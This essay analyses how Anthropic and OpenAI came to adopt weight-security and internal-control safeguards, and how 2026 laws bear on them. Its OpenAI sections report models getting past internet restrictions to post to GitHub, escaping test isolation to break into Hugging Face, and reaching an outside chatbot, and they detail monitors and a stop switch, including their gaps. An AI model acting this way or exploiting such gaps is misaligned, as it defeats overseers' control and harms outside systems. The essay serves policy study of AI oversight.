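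The table shows the security content of version 3.4, from July 2026. SL4 is RAND's level for resisting standard operations by leading state-level groups.

| When AI systems can | Anthropic's own security plan | Its recommendation to all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights |
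| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new types | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses | Security of roughly SL4 |
| Automate the work of large, top-tier research teams | Finish research projects on extreme security, and keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development | Security of roughly SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In its announcement of version 3.0 (2026), the company added that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also cited RAND's view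 that the highest level of security would probably require government help.

According to the same announcement, Anthropic could introduce ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, but it did not expect to be able to do the same at higher levels. This is close to what Ladish predicted in 2024 about the limits of commercial incentives. Anthropic had committed in the policy to more than its incentives supported, and it withdrew the commitment before it had to meet it. This is a bad sign for a safeguard that must stay in place when it becomes expensive, although a company that withdraws a promise openly is easier to hold to account than one that breaks it quietly.

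Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was harsher. He wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and he advised readers to treat the new version as a plan rather than a set of commitments. But he approved of its recommendations on insiders and SL4.

The recommendation on insiders covers much more than theft. Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate research, even a malicious employee with the highest level of access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require separating people's access, monitoring what they do, and enforcing rules on how staff may use the company's models, with no exception for the chief executive. Customers don't pay an AI company to restrict its own chief executive, so this is a clear example of a catastrophe-specific measure. But Anthropic has not promised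 to adopt it unilaterally.

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, and none of the changes it logged concerned access to the weights. The July revision did restrict access to unredacted risk reports. All staff with ordinary clearance used to receive them, but the policy now requires only that they go to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said some of the contents were too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

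### Isolated computers and a delayed training run

Anthropic publishes its more concrete security goals separately, with target dates that it can change. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company planned in February to start one to three "moonshot" projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. The candidates included continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles, and a pilot in which researchers would work with models only through an interface that blocks access to the raw weights. Anthropic chose neither and instead started work on a small prototype of how the company could operate on isolated networks, and on a method for checking that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights.

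In May, Anthropic postponed the first stage of the isolation project, due that month, until September. It wanted to concentrate on a long list of more ordinary improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. Early discussions had also made it doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. This resembles the case in which product security takes up more of a fixed budget, except that the ordinary improvements were also meant to protect the weights.

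By October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) was more optimistic. The company had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, though it had put little effort into the matching physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It also aimed to use AI, by January 2027, to search records of all its critical development work for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. The published goal doesn't mention the chief executive.

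Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that in November Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, including the protection of its weights. The company set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

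A six-week delay is long when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so it is better evidence of a motive beyond business than anything in the 2025 package. Anthropic had business motives too, since the restricted clusters also protect trade secrets and 18,000 security issues would alarm any company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision, but the attack on Hugging Face in July may still have changed what Anthropic considered prudent.

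### Who wanted the controls

Anthropic's documents rarely name the person or team who came up with a control. Formally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy and the board approves them. But the idea for a change may have come from someone else, such as an engineer.

| Control | Reason Anthropic gave | Who proposed it, on the public record | Explanation that fits best |
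|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party access | Insider risk and advanced attackers | Nobody named | Ordinary business interest, with the policy as a deadline |
| Egress limits | Time to detect the theft of very large files | Nobody named | The policy's thresholds, perhaps with help from outside research |
| Prototype of isolated networks | Possible attacks by the best-resourced attackers | Nobody named | Leaders' prior beliefs |
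| Controls on insiders up to the chief executive (recommended only) | Catastrophic misuse of very capable models from inside | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, formally | Leaders' prior beliefs |
| Restricted clusters and delayed training | A higher standard for the next generation of models | Amodei announced them | Leaders' prior beliefs, with some business interest |

One point in favor of leaders' beliefs as an explanation is that they came before the other possible causes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI risk to 2016, long before Anthropic existed. The policy's thresholds are not a fully separate explanation, because the same leaders adopted them, but they probably affected when the safeguards were introduced. Anthropic calls the policy a "forcing function" that made safeguards a requirement for launching new models, and it activated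 ASL-3 with the first model for which it could not rule out needing those protections.

Other organisations also influenced the policy. Version 2.2 credits METR with introducing the framework that Anthropic used as its model. METR's role is an example of direct advocacy by researchers who had not sold security services. Version 2.2 also says that the policy helps Anthropic meet its voluntary commitments to the White House, which were announced four days before the security post of July 2023.

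The timing of two-party access counts against conversion. Anthropic was already adopting the rule in July 2023, when Claude had been on sale for only a few months and the people securing it had little time to earn influence. Suppose the chance of seeing the rule that early was 0.1 if their influence was the cause and 0.4 if it wasn't. Seeing it would lower the probability of conversion from 25% to about 8%. These figures are guesses, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would raise the probability. A security engineer from any large technology firm could have suggested the rule as a matter of routine.

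Commercial security work did contribute more directly. Anthropic built the ASL-3 programme partly on the general security standards and certifications that software companies use to reassure their customers. Outside auditors also reviewed the early design and made what Anthropic called important suggestions. If the company followed them, paid security work improved a safeguard against catastrophe. But the auditors had been hired to review the design, and nobody needed to use standing earned in other work.

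The same control can also acquire a new purpose without anyone arguing for it. In 2025, Anthropic justified its weight security almost entirely by the risk of theft by people. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures that could block a misaligned model inside the company. This change is the kind of transfer Hobbhahn described.

The influence may also have run from concern about catastrophe to security work. The ASL-3 standard called for about 5–10% of employees to work on security and related tasks, and the share was 5.2% when Anthropic activated the standard. If the company hired people to reach that range, they got their jobs because of concern about catastrophe, which may also have given security staff some of their standing in the company.

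Leaders who worry about catastrophe can also have business reasons to guard against it. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. A safeguard that no customer would pay for may still help the business by attracting researchers, so business interest could explain somewhat costlier measures at Anthropic than at a company whose recruits don't care about safety.

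Egress limits remain the best candidate for conversion among these controls. They were not on the October 2024 list of planned controls, but they were in place by May 2025. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* confirms that in between, Anthropic had set up an executive-sponsored risk council to oversee security and had built up an in-house security team. Security staff therefore probably had a way to get such an idea heard. But somebody may have read about output limits in RAND's 2024 report, which Anthropic's policy cites as guidance. The October list was also only a summary, so it may have left out limits that were already planned. Settling the matter would require knowing who suggested the limits in those seven months, and whether managers listened because of that person's work on product security.

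## OpenAI's internal controls before and after the July 2026 incidents

Anthropic introduced many of its controls on a schedule set by its own policy, so it is hard to say what prompted them. OpenAI tightened its controls on internal models after a failure in July 2026, when models it was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. If OpenAI's security staff were already using their standing to get such controls adopted, some of the change should have come before July. If the incident was the main cause, most of it should have come afterwards.

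### Controls in place by June

One public rule directly covered OpenAI's internal models. The April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level of a dangerous capability, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI had not rated any model as Critical, so it had never had to apply the rule.

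In December 2025, OpenAI also promised security specialists a formal way to advise it when it announced a Frontier Risk Council. According to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, the council would have experienced cyber defenders work closely with the company's teams. OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that the council's advice on the boundary between useful capability and misuse would inform its safeguards. That task concerns outsiders misusing a model more than a model misbehaving inside the company, though OpenAI planned to widen it.

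Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's monitoring before the incidents comes from posts the company published in August. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier runs of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. It had not monitored every training run or test in which a model could use tools.

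OpenAI had withdrawn a model from use by its own staff. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a mathematical conjecture. OpenAI told it to post the results of one test only to the company's internal chat, but the test's public instructions said to post them to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its internet access, then followed the public instructions.

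OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from its failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. The company judged everything the safeguards missed to be minor and then restored limited access.

OpenAI disclosed all this on 20 July, at least ten weeks after the post to GitHub, according to Transformer. So the withdrawal came before the Hugging Face incident, but outsiders could not have known about it in June. OpenAI was evidently already willing to restrict a popular internal model when it had a reason. But the reason was again a failure, and Micah Carroll, the employee Transformer quotes on the improved safeguards, is a safety researcher.

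### Missed warnings

The July tests measured how well models could hack, so OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards it uses for customers. The models looked for the answers elsewhere, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the break-in the next day and told the public on 21 July.

Some of OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which the staff on call traced to one of the hacking tests. They advised that the test could continue.

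This is a problem for the influence claim. Managers had no request to listen to, because the people handling the alert did not ask for a halt. They may not have known enough to ask. The leaders who dealt with the next alert, on 5 July, did not realise how significant the communication between agents was.

OpenAI also had tools that might well have prevented the break-in, but none of them was running during the tests. Auto-review, which Apollo later tested, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the sessions checked afterwards. In later experiments, the standard instructions and software around OpenAI's customer products cut the models' tendency to attack their surroundings by a factor of more than 100. The monitors OpenAI was using by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

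Some of these tools, which were useful against a misbehaving internal model, came from commercial security work. But they help only if someone installs them where the danger is. OpenAI had a sound reason to switch off safeguards that block hacking, because they would have hidden the ability it wanted to measure. A monitor that only raised an alarm would not have interfered with that measurement.

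### August and September

OpenAI first contained the damage. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model most responsible, and it moved the model's weights to restricted storage. It also stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and it checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

A second cause appeared on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. A model with that ability could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent,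 and strengthened the protection and encryption of model weights. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading company slowing work on a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August and confirms that Astra had reached the Critical level.

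In the expanded monitoring that OpenAI described on 18 August, small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which study the model's reasoning and its actions over the whole session. The most serious alerts go straight to the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

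Under the August rule, a serious alert stops the work unless somebody can show that the alert is mistaken, whereas on 27 June the test continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it.

Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, not to OpenAI's total computing. If a job uses 1,000 chips to run a model, monitoring it takes about 200 more, though the share varies a lot between jobs.

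On 20 September, soon after OpenAI introduced the new system, a model in training used a misconfiguration to reach an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. Earlier, in May and June, two warnings had not led it to stop any tests.

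OpenAI published guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning on 28 September, while training was still paused. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such run. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star", so the guidelines were not yet a firm requirement.

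On the same day, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI later gave this as an example of holding a model back until it could meet the company's safety standards.

### October and November

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that its frontier models now train without live internet access and practise on a stored copy of the web instead. At least part of this rule was in force by 20 September, so it was not entirely a response to the September breach. OpenAI's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), describes the model in that breach as escaping from this "offline world".

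The isolation was still imperfect at that point. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after July OpenAI had kept a few connections for services such as logging and authentication. When the company had teams of its own agents attack the system, they found weaknesses in almost all of these services.

Cutting models off from the internet is also a lot of work. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that in September, an OpenAI security engineer responded to users on X who wanted the company to simply disconnect its models. The engineer said that training needs many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden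 for a company acting alone. But Anthropic had begun to limit its newer models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI was not acting alone.

In November OpenAI described a central stop switch called Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains how it works. Every research job has its own identifier, and the software running the model must get permission from Control Room before the model produces any output. If somebody has halted the job, Control Room denies permission. A halt can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software stores each permission for a short time. A monitoring model can also trigger a halt. Any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case.

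If Control Room breaks down, no model gets permission to run until the system recovers. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system. These measures directly defend against rogue deployments on the company's own computers. They would not stop a copy on somebody else's servers, because it would run without requesting Control Room's permission.

On 18 November, OpenAI described the full sequence of safety reviews, including the one required before employees can use a model. In less than four months, the company had changed almost every part of how it handles internal models.

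### Which causes fit which changes

OpenAI attributes the changes to both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said it was tightening its standards as its models grew more capable, not only responding to the breach. The incident and the finding came less than three weeks apart, so dates alone can't show how much each contributed.

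The scope of each measure helps show what prompted it. The August rule on monitoring training and tests applies to any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, which suggests that the incident prompted the rule. The requirement to monitor all other tool use applied only to Astra, and OpenAI added it on the day it announced the Astra finding. This requirement appears to follow from an earlier commitment, because the Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during development for a Critical model. OpenAI acted slightly before the framework required it to, since it had not yet confirmed the rating on 7 August.

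OpenAI's stated reasons have also varied with the audience. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry into AI. Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports Kwon as saying that the breach had prompted extra monitoring, so that staff could stop training if a model went online improperly. In August, however, OpenAI had given the Hugging Face incident and Astra as its reasons for very similar monitoring. Both accounts may be true, since OpenAI expanded its monitoring more than once, but Kwon was apologising to Australia and had an obvious reason to say that the breach there mattered.

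| Change | Situation before 20 July | Cause that fits best | Commercial reason by November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of all frontier training runs and tests | Monitors existed but did not cover the July tests | Hugging Face incident | Strong |
| Monitoring of all Astra's tool use | A general rule for Critical models, never applied | Astra finding | Strong |
| Training without live internet | Some tasks offline, but with shared services that could reach the internet | Hugging Face incident | Moderate |
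| Stopping frontier training for 11 days | One model withdrawn from staff | September breach, under stricter rules made in August | Weak |
| Central stop switch | Staff could stop tests, but less quickly and reliably | Hugging Face incident | Moderate |

By September, OpenAI was reacting more strongly to smaller failures. In spring, it withdrew a model that had posted results to a public website. In July, it paused part of its training after models broke into another company. In September, it stopped all its frontier training after a model reached a chatbot, which seems far less serious than a break-in. The earlier incidents had probably changed its rules and its leaders' beliefs, and the arrival of a more dangerous model would also have led to a stronger response.

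### Had security staff prepared the measures?

Security staff might have designed some of these safeguards before July, with managers adopting them only after the break-in. OpenAI had probably done some preparation, because a company can't invent and build a monitoring system of this size in four weeks.

OpenAI confirms this for part of the response, writing in its technical report on the incident that many of its methods for meeting higher alignment standards were "in development well before the incident". The spring monitor that followed whole sessions also looks like a forerunner of the August system. But these examples suggest that the work came mainly from alignment and safety researchers, which fits direct advocacy, or simply good research that was ready in time, better than conversion.

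OpenAI employees began warning the company's leaders and board about security before ChatGPT launched in 2022, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the matter. Employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. Reuters' sources also said that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.

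Then, in August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. If employees spent years asking for better security and the engineers arrived within weeks of an incident, it was probably the incident that persuaded management. Suppose the chance of a record of neglected warnings is 20% at a company where security staff have enough standing to win costly safeguards, and 60% where they don't. Such a record would then lower the probability of conversion from 25% to 10%.

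This evidence is limited. The sources are anonymous, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company invests heavily in security. The people who complained may not have been security staff, so the report doesn't show that anyone tried to use influence earned through commercial security work. Their complaints were also mostly about spies and secrets. But protection against spies is easier to justify to a business than protection against its own models, so a company that neglects protection against spies seems unlikely to add protection against its models as a favour to its security staff.

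Sottiaux's role comes closest to fitting the influence claim, because someone whose authority came from commercial products took charge of securing the company's internal systems. But product development is not security work, and there is no sign that Sottiaux had pressed for these changes before July.

Three documents would settle the question for any one safeguard. The first is a proposal dated before 20 July that describes the safeguard and names its authors. The second is the managers' reply, especially if they refused or postponed it. Together, these would establish that staff had prepared the safeguard and that the incident changed the managers' decision. The third is a record of why managers later chose this team's design, which would be needed to show that the team's standing mattered.

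In August, OpenAI described tools for halting tests across the company as still in development. Control Room's code repository should show when that work began and who began it. If engineers who secured customer products wrote the earliest version in spring, the case for a joint effect would be much stronger. If the earliest version dates from the last week of July, the incident alone probably explains it. The minutes of the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards to OpenAI's leaders, might contain earlier requests. The independent review of the incident by METR and Redwood Research dealt with the models' behaviour, so it is unlikely to show who asked for which safeguard.

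### Incidents also create commercial demand

An incident can quickly turn a catastrophe-specific measure into an ordinary business expense. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI spends $500 million a year running the models it needs to monitor, so monitoring them costs another $100 million. Suppose also that a serious incident would cost it $1 billion in lost contracts, legal claims and delays.

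Before July, managers might have put the yearly chance of such an incident at 2%. Even a perfect monitor would then have been worth only $20 million a year, far less than its cost. After July, they might put the chance at 50%, and a monitor that prevented half of these incidents would be worth $250 million a year. At the same price, the same safeguard has gone from far exceeding commercial need to falling well within it.

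OpenAI has also turned some of its internal safeguards into product features. It planned to release Astra with misalignment monitoring similar to its internal version, which can stop unauthorised actions in a customer's session. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in October that the tools the company had built to secure its own training should be useful to defenders generally. Product revenue may therefore cover part of the cost of safeguards against a rogue model inside OpenAI.

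OpenAI had less commercial need at the time to withdraw a popular model in spring than to expand its monitoring in August. The withdrawal is therefore better evidence of a motive beyond business, though it was a much smaller step. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to classify, because customers don't want a badly aligned model either.

The September stop is the strongest case. OpenAI stopped frontier training for 11 days while its competitors continued theirs. Many companies would have fixed the misconfiguration and restarted within a day or two. Business motives probably still played some part, since OpenAI's reputation was at stake after a summer of bad news and Reuters mentions plans for a very large stock market launch.

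The August monitoring also counts as a safeguard that survived, because it remained in force after leading to this costly stop. That is good news about OpenAI's controls, whoever was responsible for them. It would support the influence claim only if someone could show that commercial security staff had persuaded OpenAI to adopt the monitoring.

### The limits of one company and one date

OpenAI published far more about its internal safeguards after the July incident than before, so counting disclosed controls would exaggerate how much its controls changed. Outsiders learned late about the spring withdrawal and the monitoring of earlier training runs, and there may be other such controls.

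The public record of OpenAI's failures may also be incomplete. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that on 16 September OpenAI introduced a system for disclosing misaligned behaviour and described six cases, the earliest from October 2025. OpenAI had acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them. If earlier failures led to no new controls, leaving them out would make incidents seem to lead to new controls more reliably than they do.

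A single company's record also cannot show what would have happened without the break-in. Astra would still have reached the Critical level, and the Preparedness Framework would still have required safeguards during its development. Perhaps OpenAI would have introduced most of the same controls by the end of 2026, but for fewer models and with less disruption to training.

The comparison is more useful for judging which measures were not enough. Before July, OpenAI had capable monitors, a published rule about internal safeguards, an advisory council planned around security specialists, and employees who had warned about security for years. Even so, it ran its most dangerous tests without a working monitor. Any influence its security staff had was either too weak to prevent this or directed at other problems.

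### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Similar incidents at other companies give a rough idea of how much effect an incident has by itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Google later confirmed that its models had entered companies' systems during tests.

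Anthropic did not slow down at first. When OpenAI described its training pause in August, Anthropic held that it did not need one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic restricted its newer models' internet access in October and delayed its next main training run in November. If the incidents caused these decisions, the effect took months. Anthropic's incidents may have seemed less alarming to its managers than OpenAI's did, or its leaders may have been responding to new models rather than to the incidents.

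Meta and Google have publicised less. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in September for continuing rapid development, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slower pace. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta, like Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had disclosed misaligned behaviour only months after it happened. Neither Meta nor Google is known to have stopped frontier training because of a test that went wrong. An incident may therefore lead to costly controls mainly at companies whose leaders already take the danger seriously, or whose failure was too public to treat as routine.

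## Laws and government pressure as a rival explanation

A company may also adopt a safeguard because a law requires it, or because it expects a law to. By the end of 2026, three American states and the European Union had rules on internal deployment and the security of model weights. For the most part, these rules don't go as far as requiring two-party access or a delay before internal use, which might have explained much of what companies did.

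### Describing an approach or meeting a standard

California's SB 53 came first. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

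The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these developers to publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, three of which concern the safeguards at issue here. Developers must describe how they review their safeguards before using a model extensively internally, how they protect unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders, and how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

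A developer could meet all three requirements without two-party access, an egress limit or any delay before internal use, as long as it published what it did instead. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*SB 53*, 2025).

The law still has some force, because a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A voluntary promise becomes legally enforceable once the developer puts it in the framework. This could help keep a safeguard in place when it becomes costly, which is the last link in the influence claim. But the developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the penalty gives its lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

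New York's RAISE Act repeats the ten matters almost word for word. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), requires a description "in detail" and lets an office of the state's financial regulator add reporting requirements. The legislature first passed a stronger version. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that it prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. The amended version omits that prohibition. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts that the governor negotiated that version with lawmakers and signed it in March 2026.

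Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its yearly independent audit a significant step beyond the other two laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which is different from judging whether its safety plan is good. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, much like the rule evaluators proposed in their open letter.

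The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to a minimum standard. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

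The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* counts AI models among the insiders that might steal weights or sabotage work. It lists specific protections, including background checks, isolated environments for models, a register of every place where the weights are stored, and limits on the rate of output, but not approval by a second person. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. Each company also chooses which attackers it aims to resist. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, but the code does not name foreign governments.

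The code is less specific about internal use. Signatories should develop or use a model only if its risks are acceptable by criteria they define themselves. They must run lighter tests throughout development, but they have until the model goes on the market to complete the full assessment. A company could therefore give a new model to its staff months before completing that assessment.

| Rule | When the duties apply | Internal use | Insiders and weights | Minimum standard |
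|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Describe how the company manages the risk, and send the state private summaries | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights | None beyond the company's own framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | As in California, but in detail | As in California, but in detail | None beyond the company's own framework |
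| Illinois, SB 315 | Summaries from 1 January 2027, framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | As in California | As in California | None, but an auditor checks compliance |
| EU code, for signatories | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Test throughout development, with a full assessment before release | Specific measures or equivalents | Yes for security, with room for substitutes |

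Even the code's more specific passages leave companies a lot of discretion. The code offers at least 20 business days only as an example of an appropriate period for most model evaluations, so SecureBio's four days with Astra may not have violated it.

### Private reports and a high bar for incidents

SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public can't see these summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made them public, but Transformer reports that companies fiercely opposed this and legislators gave way. A single science adviser at the office reviews the summaries. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told Transformer that nobody outside can know what the companies write in them.

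The secrecy makes it harder to test whether commercial security work leads companies to adopt safeguards. A company might have told California in March 2026 that it withholds new models from staff for a week, and outsiders could not find out. The law also requires a public report only when a developer makes a model available to third parties, so a model that stays inside the company requires no public report.

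The rules on incidents are narrower still. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Mackenzie Arnold pointed out, in a post that Transformer quotes, that the incident seemingly didn't qualify as reportable under any of the three state laws. All three define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- Someone gains access to the weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
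- A catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth definition could plausibly cover the break-in. OpenAI had designed its tests to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But someone would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI rather than just escaped a badly secured environment. Arnold's reading seems right, though a determined regulator might argue otherwise.

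The first definition matters more for weight security. If a foreign government copied a company's best model, the company would not have to report it to California until somebody was hurt, so the law puts little pressure on companies to protect their weights. The committee's analysis shows that legislators created this gap as a concession to opponents when they narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm.

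SB 53 may do more for the influence of safety and security staff than for any particular safeguard. It protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report certain dangers to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An engineer who protects model weights would probably be covered, and could now get a warning to the board without spending years earning managers' trust.

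### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

The clearest public effect of these rules is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published on 28 May 2026, about nine weeks before the European Commission could begin to impose fines. The document serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the one the company keeps under the EU code. Its security section has four headings that closely match headings in the code. They cover unreleased weights, access through interfaces, insider threats and security assurance.

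Under these headings, OpenAI lists multi-person approval for access to unreleased weights, limits on the rate of access, and isolated environments that restrict outgoing connections by default. OpenAI describes the framework's contents as its current processes, and in its announcement it presents the framework as an explanation of how its practices align with the law. It does not identify any safeguard as new in either document.

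The framework therefore appears to restate existing safeguards, though any control OpenAI had introduced in April to satisfy the EU would also have counted as existing in May. But a company that had just added a costly protection would usually mention it, as OpenAI did repeatedly later that summer.

The rules seem to have changed what OpenAI assesses and who is responsible. The framework covers harmful manipulation, one of four risks that the EU code requires signatories to consider, although OpenAI says its approach to that risk is still exploratory. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes. OpenAI will review the framework at least once a year and publish material changes within 30 days, as SB 53 requires. The legal department runs the updates, as one would expect if law was the cause, but the chief information security officer is among those who can propose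 them.

The framework only partly covers internal use. Its risk processes apply to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to internal models that might circumvent oversight. SB 53 requires companies to manage risks from internal use, of which circumvention is only one example. The framework's vague wording also makes it hard to enforce. When models got out of an isolated environment two months later, OpenAI could have argued that restrictions that apply "by default" allow exceptions, or that the tests were outside the framework's scope.

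### How much adoption the laws explain

These rules explain little of the adoption of two-party access. Anthropic was adopting it in July 2023, more than two years before California's governor signed SB 53, and even the EU's list doesn't include it. But government pressure can begin before a law exists. In 2024, California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Companies that disliked such bills had a reason to show that they could regulate themselves.

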